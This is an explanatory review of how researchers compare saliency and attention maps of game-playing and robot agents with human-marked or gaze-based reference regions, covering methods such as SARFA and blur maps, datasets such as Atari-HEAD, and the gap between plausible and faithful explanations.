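# Comparing where game-playing agents attend with the regions humans mark as critical: measures and validity

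## The comparison and what it is meant to show

To find out which parts of a chess board or Atari screen drove a program's move, researchers compute a saliency map, a set of scores estimating how much each pixel, square or object affects the program's output. Many then measure how closely the map agrees with a reference region, the parts of the same board or screen that people looked at or marked as important. Researchers have used such comparisons to rank methods of making saliency maps, to explain why a program loses, and to argue that a program plays somewhat like a person.

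*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) works through a chess position in which White is to move and the engine Stockfish puts a bishop on b6, trapping Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. The move works because a white knight on a4 guards the bishop. White's queen, on d1, plays no part. Yet two older methods mark it as important, including the one from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues). Applied to chess, both methods remove a piece, have the engine evaluate the position again, and record how much the evaluation changed. Removing a queen changes the evaluation of almost any position. Puri and colleagues' method discounts changes that affect all moves alike, and its map does not mark White's queen.

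Puri and colleagues made that judgment about the queen themselves. To test their method more broadly, they asked three experts to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles, and their method's maps matched the majority's marks better than the older maps did. The result shows which method best picks out the pieces a strong player would name. Stockfish, however, found its moves with a heuristic evaluation and a search through possible continuations, which is presumably not how the experts found theirs.

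### Agents, values, maps and attention

An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game based on what it observes. Its policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. Most agents in this literature learned their policies by reinforcement learning, in which they played, received rewards such as points, and adjusted their policies to earn more. Stockfish is an exception, but the same terms apply to it.

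*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the action value as the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and then follows its policy. This definition helps clarify the disagreement over the white queen. Removing the queen shifts the values of all White's moves by roughly the same amount, whereas removing the knight on a4 changes the value of the chosen move, bishop to b6, much more than the others. A method that records any change in value will therefore mark both pieces, while one that looks for changes specific to the chosen move will mark only the knight.

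Atari agents take pixels as input, with no separate game pieces to remove, so Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the agent's output changes. Other methods use the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change with a tiny change in each pixel.

Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how strongly each part of the input is passed on. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose network gives every location on a grid a weight, multiplies the information at each location by that weight, and adds up the results. A location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. A large weight is harder to interpret because the rest of the network may not use the information it receives, and Mott and colleagues caution that their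 maps may not fully explain a decision. A clear example is the chess network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), where most of the attention components specialise in how one kind of piece moves and keep that pattern even after the last such piece has left the board.

Papers also use "attention" for what human eyes and minds do, and often for any saliency map of an agent. Using the same word for all of these makes agreement between people and programs seem more significant than it is. A gaze map (a smoothed record of where players' eyes rested), attention weights and a blur-based saliency map measure three different things.

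### Three purposes

Puri and colleagues compare maps with experts' marks to judge the methods that produce the maps. They keep the agent fixed, vary the method, and rate highest the method whose maps best match the marks. This assumes that the marks show what the agent's choice depends on. The assumption is reasonable for a puzzle with a single correct move, because the rules of chess determine which pieces make the move work, and an engine that reliably finds the move must be sensitive to those pieces in some way. It is much less reasonable for an agent that plays badly, or well but strangely.

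Researchers get better evidence about a method by testing it on agents they have trained to depend on a known cue. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, which showed the move a strong agent would most probably make, and trained new agents to copy that agent's moves. Control agents saw random hint pixels and had to use the game itself. Both kinds played at or above human baselines, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps distinguished them in all three games tested, and the test did not rely on human opinion about what matters in the games.

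The comparison can also be used to diagnose an agent's failures. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected frames from just before an Atari agent lost a life and tested whether its attention map matched the human one less closely than usual. It did in Montezuma's Revenge, and they concluded that the agent was failing to pick out the relevant objects. In Ms. Pac-Man the maps matched more closely than usual before a death, which suggested that the agent attended to the right things but chose the wrong action. Such a diagnosis needs an agent map that shows what the agent's decisions depend on, a human reference that covers what mattered in the frame, and ordinary frames for comparison. It becomes convincing when changing the game or the training to address the diagnosed problem removes the failure.

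The most ambitious purpose of the comparison is to claim that an agent thinks like a human. Guo and colleagues go some way in this direction when they suggest that deep reinforcement learning agents can serve as models of human gaze, decisions and brain activity. Overlap supports this claim least, because two players can need the same object and use it differently. In one of their Breakout frames, the agent's map and the human map both highlight the ball, but the agent misses it when it could still have saved it. Evidence for similar thinking would have to show that the agent and people use the region's contents alike, for instance that the same change to the position alters both their choices in the same way. Guo and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by manipulating the game.

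### Plausibility and faithfulness

Much of the trouble involves the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished for language programs in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A map is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people consider important, and faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the agent's output depends on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely a program's highlights resemble human ones. An overlap score between an agent's map and a human-marked region measures plausibility in the same way.

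Suppose an agent plays Breakout, the game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. If the game unfolds the same way every time, the displayed score shows how far the game has progressed, and an agent could learn which moves to make at which score while mostly ignoring the ball. A map of this agent's attention that highlighted the ball would seem plausible to people and overlap well with human gaze, but it would be wrong. An accurate map would highlight the score, overlap with almost nothing a human looks at, and therefore rank below the inaccurate one.

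The example is invented but plausible. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, noted that the second screen of bricks in Breakout differs from the first only in the score, and that the best agents of the time stalled at around 450 of a possible 896 points. Their gradient maps highlighted the score pixels. They proposed training an agent without those pixels as a check, but reported no such experiment. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered the displayed score in another Atari game, Amidar, and found that the agent played worse while its saliency maps hardly changed.

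People are also poor at guessing what an agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students a video of a hint-pixel agent playing Breakout, and 67.7% said it was mainly using the ball. A map that highlighted the ball would have confirmed what most of them already believed.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-made labels. Applied strictly, their rule would also exclude the 100 chess puzzles. That may be too severe where the rules of the game determine the answer, but their reason is good. An explanation method also has to work when the program makes mistakes, and in those cases human labels describe what the program should have used.

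They are just as wary of usefulness as a test. Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to forty players, who solved 72% of them with the new maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with the two older kinds. These differences are large and matter for teaching chess, but a map can help a player find the right move without reflecting how the engine found it. There is also no agreed direct test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness in language-model research as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

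### A chain of choices

Reporting that an agent attends to what humans attend to involves six choices, each of which can change the result: the map, the reference, the measure, the threshold, the baseline and the interpretation.

The white queen example has already shown this for the map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case relevant to the Breakout example, in which blur-based and gradient-based maps gave the displayed score more weight than did maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the network. One suggested reason is imprecision. When the agent's figure moves close to the score, some of the figure's importance may be attributed to the score.

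The human reference can differ depending on whether it records where people look or what they mark as critical. Psychological research cited in *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* (2019) found that chess experts look at empty squares more often than intermediate players do. Puri and colleagues' method cannot mark an empty square, because there is no piece on it to remove. It would lose points for missing those squares if the reference were a gaze map, but not if the reference were a set of marked pieces.

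The choice of measure can change how network designs rank. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) scored five designs against recorded human gaze using three measures. On the racing game Enduro, one design came first on two measures but fourth on the other, which doesn't count agreement that comes only from highlighting where players usually look.

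Some measures, such as intersection-over-union (the shared area of two regions divided by their combined area), also require a threshold that turns graded scores into a region. Suppose experts marked four pieces, and a map ranks three of them at the top, then four irrelevant pieces, then the last marked one. The same map scores 3/4 if the region includes the top three pieces and 4/8 if it includes the top eight.

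Measuring the effect of training requires a baseline. Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.320 between trained agents' maps and human maps, but untrained networks already reached 0.170. Comparing the trained agents with zero instead of with untrained networks would make the effect of training look about twice as large as it was.

Researchers have been least rigorous about interpretation. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had used saliency maps to make. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

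### From heatmaps to scores

Early work relied mostly on inspecting saliency maps by eye. In 2017 Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of agents playing Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and described the strategies they saw. For example, as the Pong agent set up its winning shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent.

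Mousavi, Schukat and colleagues (2016) made an earlier quantitative comparison in *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments*. They showed three people recordings of an agent playing five Atari games and had them click where they thought a player should look. In four of the games, the agent's attention weights predicted the clicks better than two standard models of eye-catching image features did. In Phoenix, one of the standard models predicted them better.

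More human data became available in 2019 with Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of eye movements recorded during 44 hours of play across 16 games. Nikulin and colleagues used it for their comparison and concluded that all their designs beat chance and none was clearly best. In their own results, however, one design scored below chance on Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Guo and colleagues followed in 2020 with a study of 540 trained agents across six games. Because agents often reach positions that expert players never do, the study used a network trained on human gaze to predict where a person would have looked.

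Later work has questioned gaze as the reference and extended the comparison to new kinds of agent. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, object that eye-tracking misses covert attention, which is mental focus on things a player is not looking at. They infer human attention maps from players' moves instead. *CAMAL* (2026) reports intersection-over-union between agents' attention and the regions that matter for the task. *CR-Eyes* (2026) models how players sample an Atari screen with their eyes and compares the model's fixations with predicted human gaze. Over whole episodes, people looked mostly at the centre of the screen, while the model's fixations stayed in the upper-left corner, where the player's character first appears.

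## Producing a map of what the agent relies on

To make a saliency map, a researcher must choose what to change in the agent's input, what to replace it with and which output to measure. Different choices can give different maps of the same agent on the same frame. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribute much of the disagreement between methods to choices like these, which papers often leave unstated. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the inputs and 0 means unrelated ones.

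### Blurring patches and masking objects

Greydanus and colleagues make a blurred copy of the whole frame, pick a pixel, and blend the copy into the original around that pixel, most strongly at the centre and fading out over a few pixels. They then run the agent on the altered frame and compare its output with the original output:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the altered one, and π(I) lists the network's raw outputs, one per action, before the network turns them into probabilities. The expression in double bars is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of outputs. Suppose the raw outputs for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The differences are 1, 0 and −1, so S is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring a patch of empty background changes none of the outputs, so S is 0. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this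 at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs of the agent for an 80-by-80 frame, and enlarge the result to full size.

They chose a blur because a plain grey square would add its own edges and colours, which the agent might react to. A blur mostly makes the agent less sure where something is. It also leaves a large, evenly coloured area almost unchanged, so such an area scores low however much the agent depends on it.

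A region can also score low because these agents carry over information from earlier frames, while the method blurs only the current one. When the ball is missing from the map in Pong, the agent may still be tracking the ball's path using earlier frames. The map shows only that the agent's output did not depend on seeing the ball in the current frame.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with whole objects instead of patches. Their program finds each object on the screen by matching it against stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour, and computes

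w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where Q is the action value, a is the chosen action, and s and s′ are the screen with and without the object. A positive w means that the object's presence raises the reward the agent expects, as a pellet should in Ms. Pac-Man. A negative w means that the agent would expect more without it, as with a ghost. The squared blur score loses this sign. In a comparison with human marks the sign needs some care, since a player would presumably mark the dangerous ghost and the tasty pellet alike, and a researcher who kept only the positive scores would drop the ghost.

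Maps of objects are easier to read than maps of pixels, but they can only show objects that match a stored picture. If nobody supplied a picture of the displayed score, the map cannot highlight the score, even for an agent that depends on it. People choose the stored pictures and also mark the reference regions, so part of any agreement between the map and those regions comes from people's choices rather than from what the agent relies on.

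### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient map requires no altered frames. One backward pass through the network gives ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, the rate of change of the action value with respect to each pixel, so the method takes much less computation than blurring.

The gradient's rates hold only for tiny changes to pixels, whereas play involves larger ones, such as a ball moving or vanishing. Greydanus and colleagues point out that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic screens, and they found the resulting maps poor. The method also requires a differentiable network whose internals the researcher can access, which rules out Stockfish.

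One refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual frame and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the reference. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the two images. The reference is often an all-black image, which gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the agent relies on that pixel. In Breakout, this includes the gap the agent digs through the wall of bricks.

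Layer-wise relevance propagation, which *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses as its main method, divides the network's output backwards through the layers. If the chosen action has a value of 10, and three units in the layer below contributed 6, 3 and 1 to it, they receive relevance of 6, 3 and 1. Each unit passes its share on in the same way until the whole amount has reached the pixels. Variants differ in how they split the shares. Sarpong and Commey note that one variant, on a common type of network without bias terms, gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, so the propagation and gradient families are closer than their descriptions suggest. Saulières describes another variant that follows only selected units in each layer. Its maps are compact and easy to look at but leave out the smaller contributions.

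### SARFA and the two disputed pieces

SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) is the method Puri and colleagues tested on chess puzzles. It needs only the agent's action values, so it works on Stockfish as well as on neural networks. For each piece, it compares the position s with s′, the same position without that piece.

The first step turns action values into probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total:

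P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The drop in the probability of the chosen action â is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). A large Δp means that removing the piece makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others.

In the second step, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the same kind of probabilities over the remaining ones, and measures how far they shift when the piece disappears. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows without limit as they come apart. A simple formula turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

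K = 1 / (1 + D)

The saliency of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A piece with Δp = 0.4 gets a score S of about 0.56 if its removal hardly disturbs the other moves (D = 0.1, K = 0.91), and about 0.31 if it disturbs them a great deal (D = 3, K = 0.25). A divergence of 3 is large. It arises, for example, when one alternative that had 5% of the remaining probability takes nearly all of it, yet the score falls by less than half. SARFA therefore lowers the scores of such pieces without excluding them, and the threshold determines whether they end up inside the agent's region.

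The score uses the harmonic mean because both quantities have to be high. With an ordinary average, a piece whose removal changes nothing (Δp = 0, K = 1) would score 0.5. Puri and colleagues also tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum, and the harmonic mean agreed best with experts' marks on their chess puzzles, which is evidence of plausibility only.

Two pieces in the position from the previous section, where Stockfish plays its bishop to b6, show what each half of the formula does. The first is the white queen on d1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bishop to b6 is worth 3 pawns, two other moves are worth 1 and 0, and removing the queen lowers all three values by 9. The object-masking score is then 9, and the squared change over all outputs is larger. But the softmax depends only on the differences between values, which stay the same. The chosen move has a probability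 of 0.84 before and after, so Δp is zero and SARFA gives the queen a score of zero.

The second is Black's pawn on c6. Removing it doesn't change the value of the chosen move, bishop to b6, but makes another move, bishop to b4, much better. Because probabilities add up to one, this lowers the probability of the chosen move, so Δp alone would wrongly mark the pawn as important. The divergence over the other moves corrects this by lowering the pawn's score.

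| Piece removed | Effect on the moves | Squared change over all outputs | Fall in the chosen move's value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, d1 | All lose about the same | High | High | Low |
| Black pawn, c6 | A rival move improves | High | Low | Low |
| White knight, a4 | The chosen move loses most | High | High | High |

All three columns describe real effects on Stockfish's evaluation, but they differ in which effects count as reasons for the move. SARFA's column looks the most sensible as an account of those reasons.

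SARFA also has weaknesses. Its softmax depends on the units of the action values. If a move is one pawn better than its only rival, its probability is 0.73 when values are measured in pawns and practically 1 when they are measured in hundredths of a pawn. The formula also makes sense only when Δp is positive, so the map can't properly show a piece that counts against the chosen move. Because SARFA removes one piece at a time, it can miss pieces that back each other up. If two knights guard the same bishop and one would be enough, removing either knight changes little, so both score low.

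### Explaining the action or the value of the state

Besides the policy, Greydanus and colleagues' agents output an estimate of the state's value, which is the total reward the agent expects from the current position onwards. Blurring gives a separate map for this estimate, S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))², and the two maps generally highlight very different regions. In Breakout, the trained agent's policy map highlighted the ball and paddle, while the value map highlighted the upper-left corner, where a tunnel through the bricks would bring many points. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted the alien the agent was about to aim at, while the value map still highlighted one it had just destroyed.

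Many Atari agents do not separate how good a position is from how much better one action is than the others. A deep Q-network (DQN), the basic design in this field, outputs only one value per action. If these values are 50, 51 and 49, nearly all of each number reflects how good the position is, and the small differences decide the action. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) separates the two parts by subtracting the average over all actions from each value. The best action here has an advantage of 51 − 50 = 1, and a map of that number shows what favours this action over the others.

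The displayed score in Ms. Pac-Man is a good test case because it helps an agent estimate the value of a state but, under the game's rules, has no bearing on which way the agent should turn. In the maps Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the score, while all the other methods often did.

A comparison with human marks can mislead when the experts were asked to mark something other than what the map measures. Puri and colleagues asked their experts to mark the pieces important for playing the correct move. A map of the state's value would score badly against those marks because it includes the queen, even if it perfectly showed how Stockfish values the position. Had the experts marked whatever mattered in the position as a whole, many would surely have included the queen, and SARFA would have lost points for leaving it out. In either case, the low score would result from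 this mismatch and would not be evidence about the agent.

### Testing the maps without human marks

Huber and colleagues tested five methods on DQN agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 states from each game. Two were the blur map and SARFA, and the other three, occlusion, RISE and LIME, came from image recognition. Occlusion covers one small square at a time with a solid colour and records the fall in the chosen action's value. RISE hides random parts of the frame many times and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar colour, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the patches that remain.

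In the first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should change a great deal.

Most of the maps changed when the agent's parameters were randomized. The blur map changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer affects the agent's choice most directly. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made hardly any difference, but keeping the blur and scoring only the chosen action made the map far more sensitive to the parameters. The problem is therefore that the method adds up changes over all actions. Puri and colleagues had objected to this in the case of the white queen,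 and this test supports their objection without relying on human opinion about what matters.

LIME also did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. Huber and colleagues suspect that this result is misleading, because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whichever network it is explaining, so the patch edges stay the same. Passing this test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map is correct.

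The second test starts from a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran four versions, covering the frame with either black or random noise and measuring either the action value or the advantage. They also scored random maps as a baseline.

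No method did well in all four versions. With a black cover, SARFA was best at identifying pixels that mattered for the advantage in three of the four games, and occlusion was best for the action value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. With a noise cover and the advantage as the output, random maps beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Part of the reason shows up in the advantage scores for Ms. Pac-Man when SARFA itself uses different ways of hiding pixels:

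| Map | Test with black cover | Test with noise cover |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, hiding pixels with black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, hiding pixels with blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Although the scores vary widely from state to state, the map made with black clearly scores best when the test also uses black, and worse than a random map when the test uses noise. The test therefore partly measures whether the map and the test hide pixels in the same way. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so covering an object in black effectively deletes it, and the resulting map shows which objects' presence mattered. A blur-based map shows where the agent needed sharp detail, so neither is simply a map of what the agent relied on.

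*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes the same sensitivity to the size of the altered patches, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures, so the sensitivity is evidently not specific to Atari.

Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and used the uncovering test to choose among them. They warn against the usual practice of adjusting settings until the maps look reasonable, since that can produce convincing maps that do not match the agent's reasoning. This matters even more in a study of overlap, because a researcher who tunes a map by eye fits it to one human's idea of what is important and will then find that it agrees with other humans.

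No one has an agent whose true reasons are known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address this problem through the console in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the Atari in software so that gradients can pass through it, and their version exactly reproduces the reference emulator's screens and memory in all 64 games they ran. Because they know every step from joystick to pixel, they can check a map of what caused a pixel against the real mechanism. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from joystick to screen. The system being explained is the console, so a method that succeeds on it could still fail on a trained network.

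### Attention weights as a map

Some agents produce a map as they play. Nikulin and colleagues inserted a small attention module into a standard Atari network, between the layers that process the image and the layers that choose the action. The module weights the locations on a coarse grid, much as Mott and colleagues' agent does. To display the weights, Nikulin and colleagues shade the area of the screen that feeds each location, more brightly for larger weights, and add the brightness where areas overlap. In the standard network, each area is 36 pixels wide on a screen 84 pixels wide, so the map is blurry. Their alternative network with smaller areas gave sharper maps but lower game scores.

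Transformer agents, which now dominate robot control, contain attention throughout. A vision-language-action model cuts the camera image into patches, reads them together with a written instruction, and computes the robot's next movement. At each layer, several attention heads assign every patch a weight for its contribution to the action. *ATA* (2026) gives the usual recipe for a map, which is to pick a layer and average over its H heads:

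Ψ(i, j) = (1/H) Σ A(i, j)

where A(i, j) is one head's weight for the patch in row i and column j. If one head in eight puts all its weight on a cup and the others look elsewhere, the cup gets only 0.125, even if that one head controls the grip. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compare maps of this type with the true outlines of objects in a simulator.

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019. They found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions in language models, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts. In the same year, Serrano and Smith reported that removing the words with the highest weights often had little effect on the prediction, while removing words with low weights sometimes ruined it.

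Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, also in 2019, with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged, although a network learns both together. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They found it harder than Jain and Wallace's result suggested to train whole models that reached the same predictions with different attention weights. The original weights were also more useful than the new ones when given to a simpler model.

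Both sides have a point. The reply shows that attention can still provide clues about what the agent relies on, but not that an attention weight measures influence, since later layers may ignore information from a heavily weighted patch.

Work from 2026 mostly strengthens the sceptical side. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) took models that answer questions about images and replaced the learned attention scores in selected layers with random noise. One model's score went from 86.5 to 87.5 on an object-recognition test and from 63.3 to 62.9 on visual mathematics. The answers therefore barely depended on what a map of the original scores in those layers would have shown. *STAR* (2026) steers a robot model's actions by changing its internal state, and finds that the attention maps and the share of attention on the object the robot is handling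 stay much the same.

Shi and colleagues blocked all attention from the action to the image in two robot models. On one set of ten tasks, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 93.5% to zero and that of OpenVLA from 58% to 1%. This suggests that the action needs information from the image, even if the exact spread of attention weights over its patches may matter less. On another set of tasks, OpenVLA still succeeded 44% of the time with this attention blocked, against 75.5% normally. This is probably because the words of the instruction had already absorbed information from the image and the action drew on those words, a route that an action-to-image map leaves out.

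Researchers can also train a model's attention to resemble human gaze. *GazeAct* (2026) adds a training penalty that grows as a robot model's attention departs from the recorded gaze of human operators. This may well help the robot learn, but any resulting overlap between its attention map and human gaze shows that the penalty worked. Researchers would need another method to find out what the robot's actions depend on.

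Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, return to hiding parts of the image and measuring how the predicted action changes. They report that their maps are more faithful than those from existing methods. They also compute the share of the measured influence that falls on parts of the scene irrelevant to the task. This share predicts how well a robot performs in conditions that differ from its training.

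## Obtaining the human reference regions

Researchers must decide which parts of a screen are relevant before they can measure how much of an agent's attention map falls on them. They have asked experts, tracked players' eyes, read object positions from a simulator, and inferred the relevant regions from the actions people took. These methods can give quite different regions for the same frame because they measure different things.

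| Reference | Question behind it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' marks | What matters for this move? | Things that matter for other moves |
| Gaze map | Where did the eyes rest? | Things the player remembers or sees peripherally |
| Assessors' clicks | Where should a player look? | Things a player can track without looking |
| Simulator mask | Where are the task objects? | Which object matters right now |
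| Map inferred from play | What predicts the person's action? | Things the person noticed that did not change the action |

In a Breakout frame where the ball is falling towards the paddle, an expert would probably mark the ball and the paddle. A gaze map might show only the ball, or the empty spot where the player expects it to arrive. A simulator mask could include the ball, the paddle and every remaining brick. An agent that relies only on the ball could match the gaze map well and the simulator mask badly without playing any differently.

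### Experts' marks on chess puzzles

Three experts with Elo ratings above 2200, roughly master strength, marked pieces in Puri and colleagues' chess puzzles. Each puzzle has a single correct move, and a piece went into the reference region if at least two of the three experts had marked it as important for that move.

A majority vote is a sensible way to remove occasional marking errors. If each of three experts independently marks an important piece 80% of the time and an unimportant one 10% of the time, a majority will mark the important piece about 90% of the time and the unimportant one about 3% of the time.

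The vote also removes real differences of opinion. If all three experts mark the queen and rook that give checkmate, but one adds a bishop covering an escape square, another a pawn blocking an escape square, and the third a knight keeping a defender busy, the reference region keeps only the queen and rook. That is fewer pieces than any expert marked, and a map that highlights the bishop loses points even though one expert marked it. A piece with two marks also counts the same as a piece with three. Because the vote treats each piece separately, it can produce a region that no expert chose. If one expert marks the rook and bishop, another the rook and knight, and the third the bishop and knight, the region includes all three pieces.

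The experts explained the correct move, which may differ from the agent's move. This hardly matters for Stockfish, which presumably solves nearly all the puzzles. But a weaker program might capture a pawn and lose. An accurate map of that decision would highlight the pawn, and its poor agreement with the experts' marks would not mean the map was wrong. A researcher could compute the map for the correct move instead, because SARFA can score any legal move, but that map would describe a move the program did not choose. It seems better to have the experts mark the position again for the move the program played, and to report those positions separately.

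Puzzles are also an easy case, because a position with one correct move usually has a handful of pieces that make the move work. In a quiet position with several reasonable moves, experts would probably agree less about what matters, so a reference region based on their votes would be less meaningful.

### Masks from a simulator

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so it can supply a mask for any frame with almost no extra work, including frames no person has seen. People still have to choose which objects belong in the mask, and that choice can change the result.

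When Shi and colleagues compared robot models' attention with masks of only the task's objects, OpenVLA had a higher intersection-over-union than π0.5 (0.150 to 0.138). When the masks also included the robot, π0.5 scored higher (0.223 to 0.197). Both masks are defensible, since a robot has to know where its gripper is. Researchers face the same choice in games, where they have to decide whether the player's character counts as a task object.

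Masks work best when the experimenters know that part of the image is irrelevant. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on five simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, after replacing the background with unrelated video. It scored how well the agents' maps picked out the task-relevant pixels. Because the video is irrelevant to the task, an agent whose map highlights it has probably been distracted. In an ordinary game frame, however, nearly every object could matter at some point, so a mask of all of them gives little information about what a person would attend to at that moment.

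### Gaze recorded during play

Most comparisons in Atari use gaze data from the Atari-HEAD dataset (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019, *Atari-HEAD*). The full dataset contains 117 hours of play across 20 games and about 8 million actions, and is larger than the release that Nikulin and colleagues used. Only four people played, all amateurs who knew the games.

In Atari-HEAD, the game pauses at every frame until the player presses a key, and holding the key down runs it at 20 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues call this semi-frame-by-frame play. At normal speed, Atari games usually run at 60 frames a second, and a person takes 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so the action recorded with a frame is often a response to a much earlier one. In a Breakout example they give, the player moved the paddle 17 frames late and missed the ball. Semi-frame-by-frame play also helped players score much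 higher. In Breakout they averaged 440 points in 15 minutes, while earlier studies had reported human averages of about 30.

The pauses also change where people look. In one simple frame of Frostbite, the player looked at one place and decided within 217 milliseconds, but in a crowded frame the player looked at several places and took 1,158 milliseconds. The gaze data therefore show what people look at when they have time to think. This suits a comparison with an agent that processes the game frame by frame, but makes the data a less natural record of real-time Atari play.

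An eye tracker recorded the players' gaze 1,000 times a second. Researchers express its accuracy in degrees of visual angle, the angle that something takes up at the eye. The screen was 44.6 degrees wide, and the average error at the end of a session was 0.40 degrees. To turn separate gaze positions into a map, researchers usually put a small blurred spot at each one and add up the spots:

G(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − g‖² / 2σ²)

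Here x is a point on the screen, the sum runs over the gaze positions g recorded for the frame, and σ, which sets the width of the blur, is one degree. The researcher then scales the map so it adds up to 1. About 39% of each spot's weight lies within one degree of the gaze position and 86% within two. The blur is meant to cover roughly the area a person sees sharply, and it also allows for the tracker's error. But when a person looks at a tiny ball, the blurred patch may be wider than the ball, in which case an agent map that marks the ball precisely can't match it perfectly.

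A map for a single frame also shows very little. Dividing the 117 hours by the number of actions gives about 53 milliseconds per frame. Even the quick Frostbite decision involved a look about four times that long, so most frames catch only part of one look. If a player glances at a ghost and then at a pellet, the spot is on the ghost for one run of frames and on the pellet for the next, although the player was probably thinking about both throughout.

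Gaze data from chess has the same problem. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* recorded 30 people solving chess problems, but maps from single players were too sparse to train a network. The researchers therefore averaged all the players' maps into one for each of 11 checkmate problems. This mixes nine experts with intermediate and casual players, even though experts look at the board differently. The experts' ratings ranged from 1759 to 2150, so none would have qualified for Puri and colleagues' panel.

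To get more training data, the same project also used a rule to generate maps from about 2,000 online games. The rule highlighted the squares where each move began and ended, with a fainter line between them. These maps are based on assumptions about where players look, not on recorded eye movements.

### Frames that only the agent reaches

Recorded gaze exists only for frames that people saw while playing, and an agent that plays differently soon reaches other frames. *CR-Eyes* had this problem because its episodes did not match any in Atari-HEAD.

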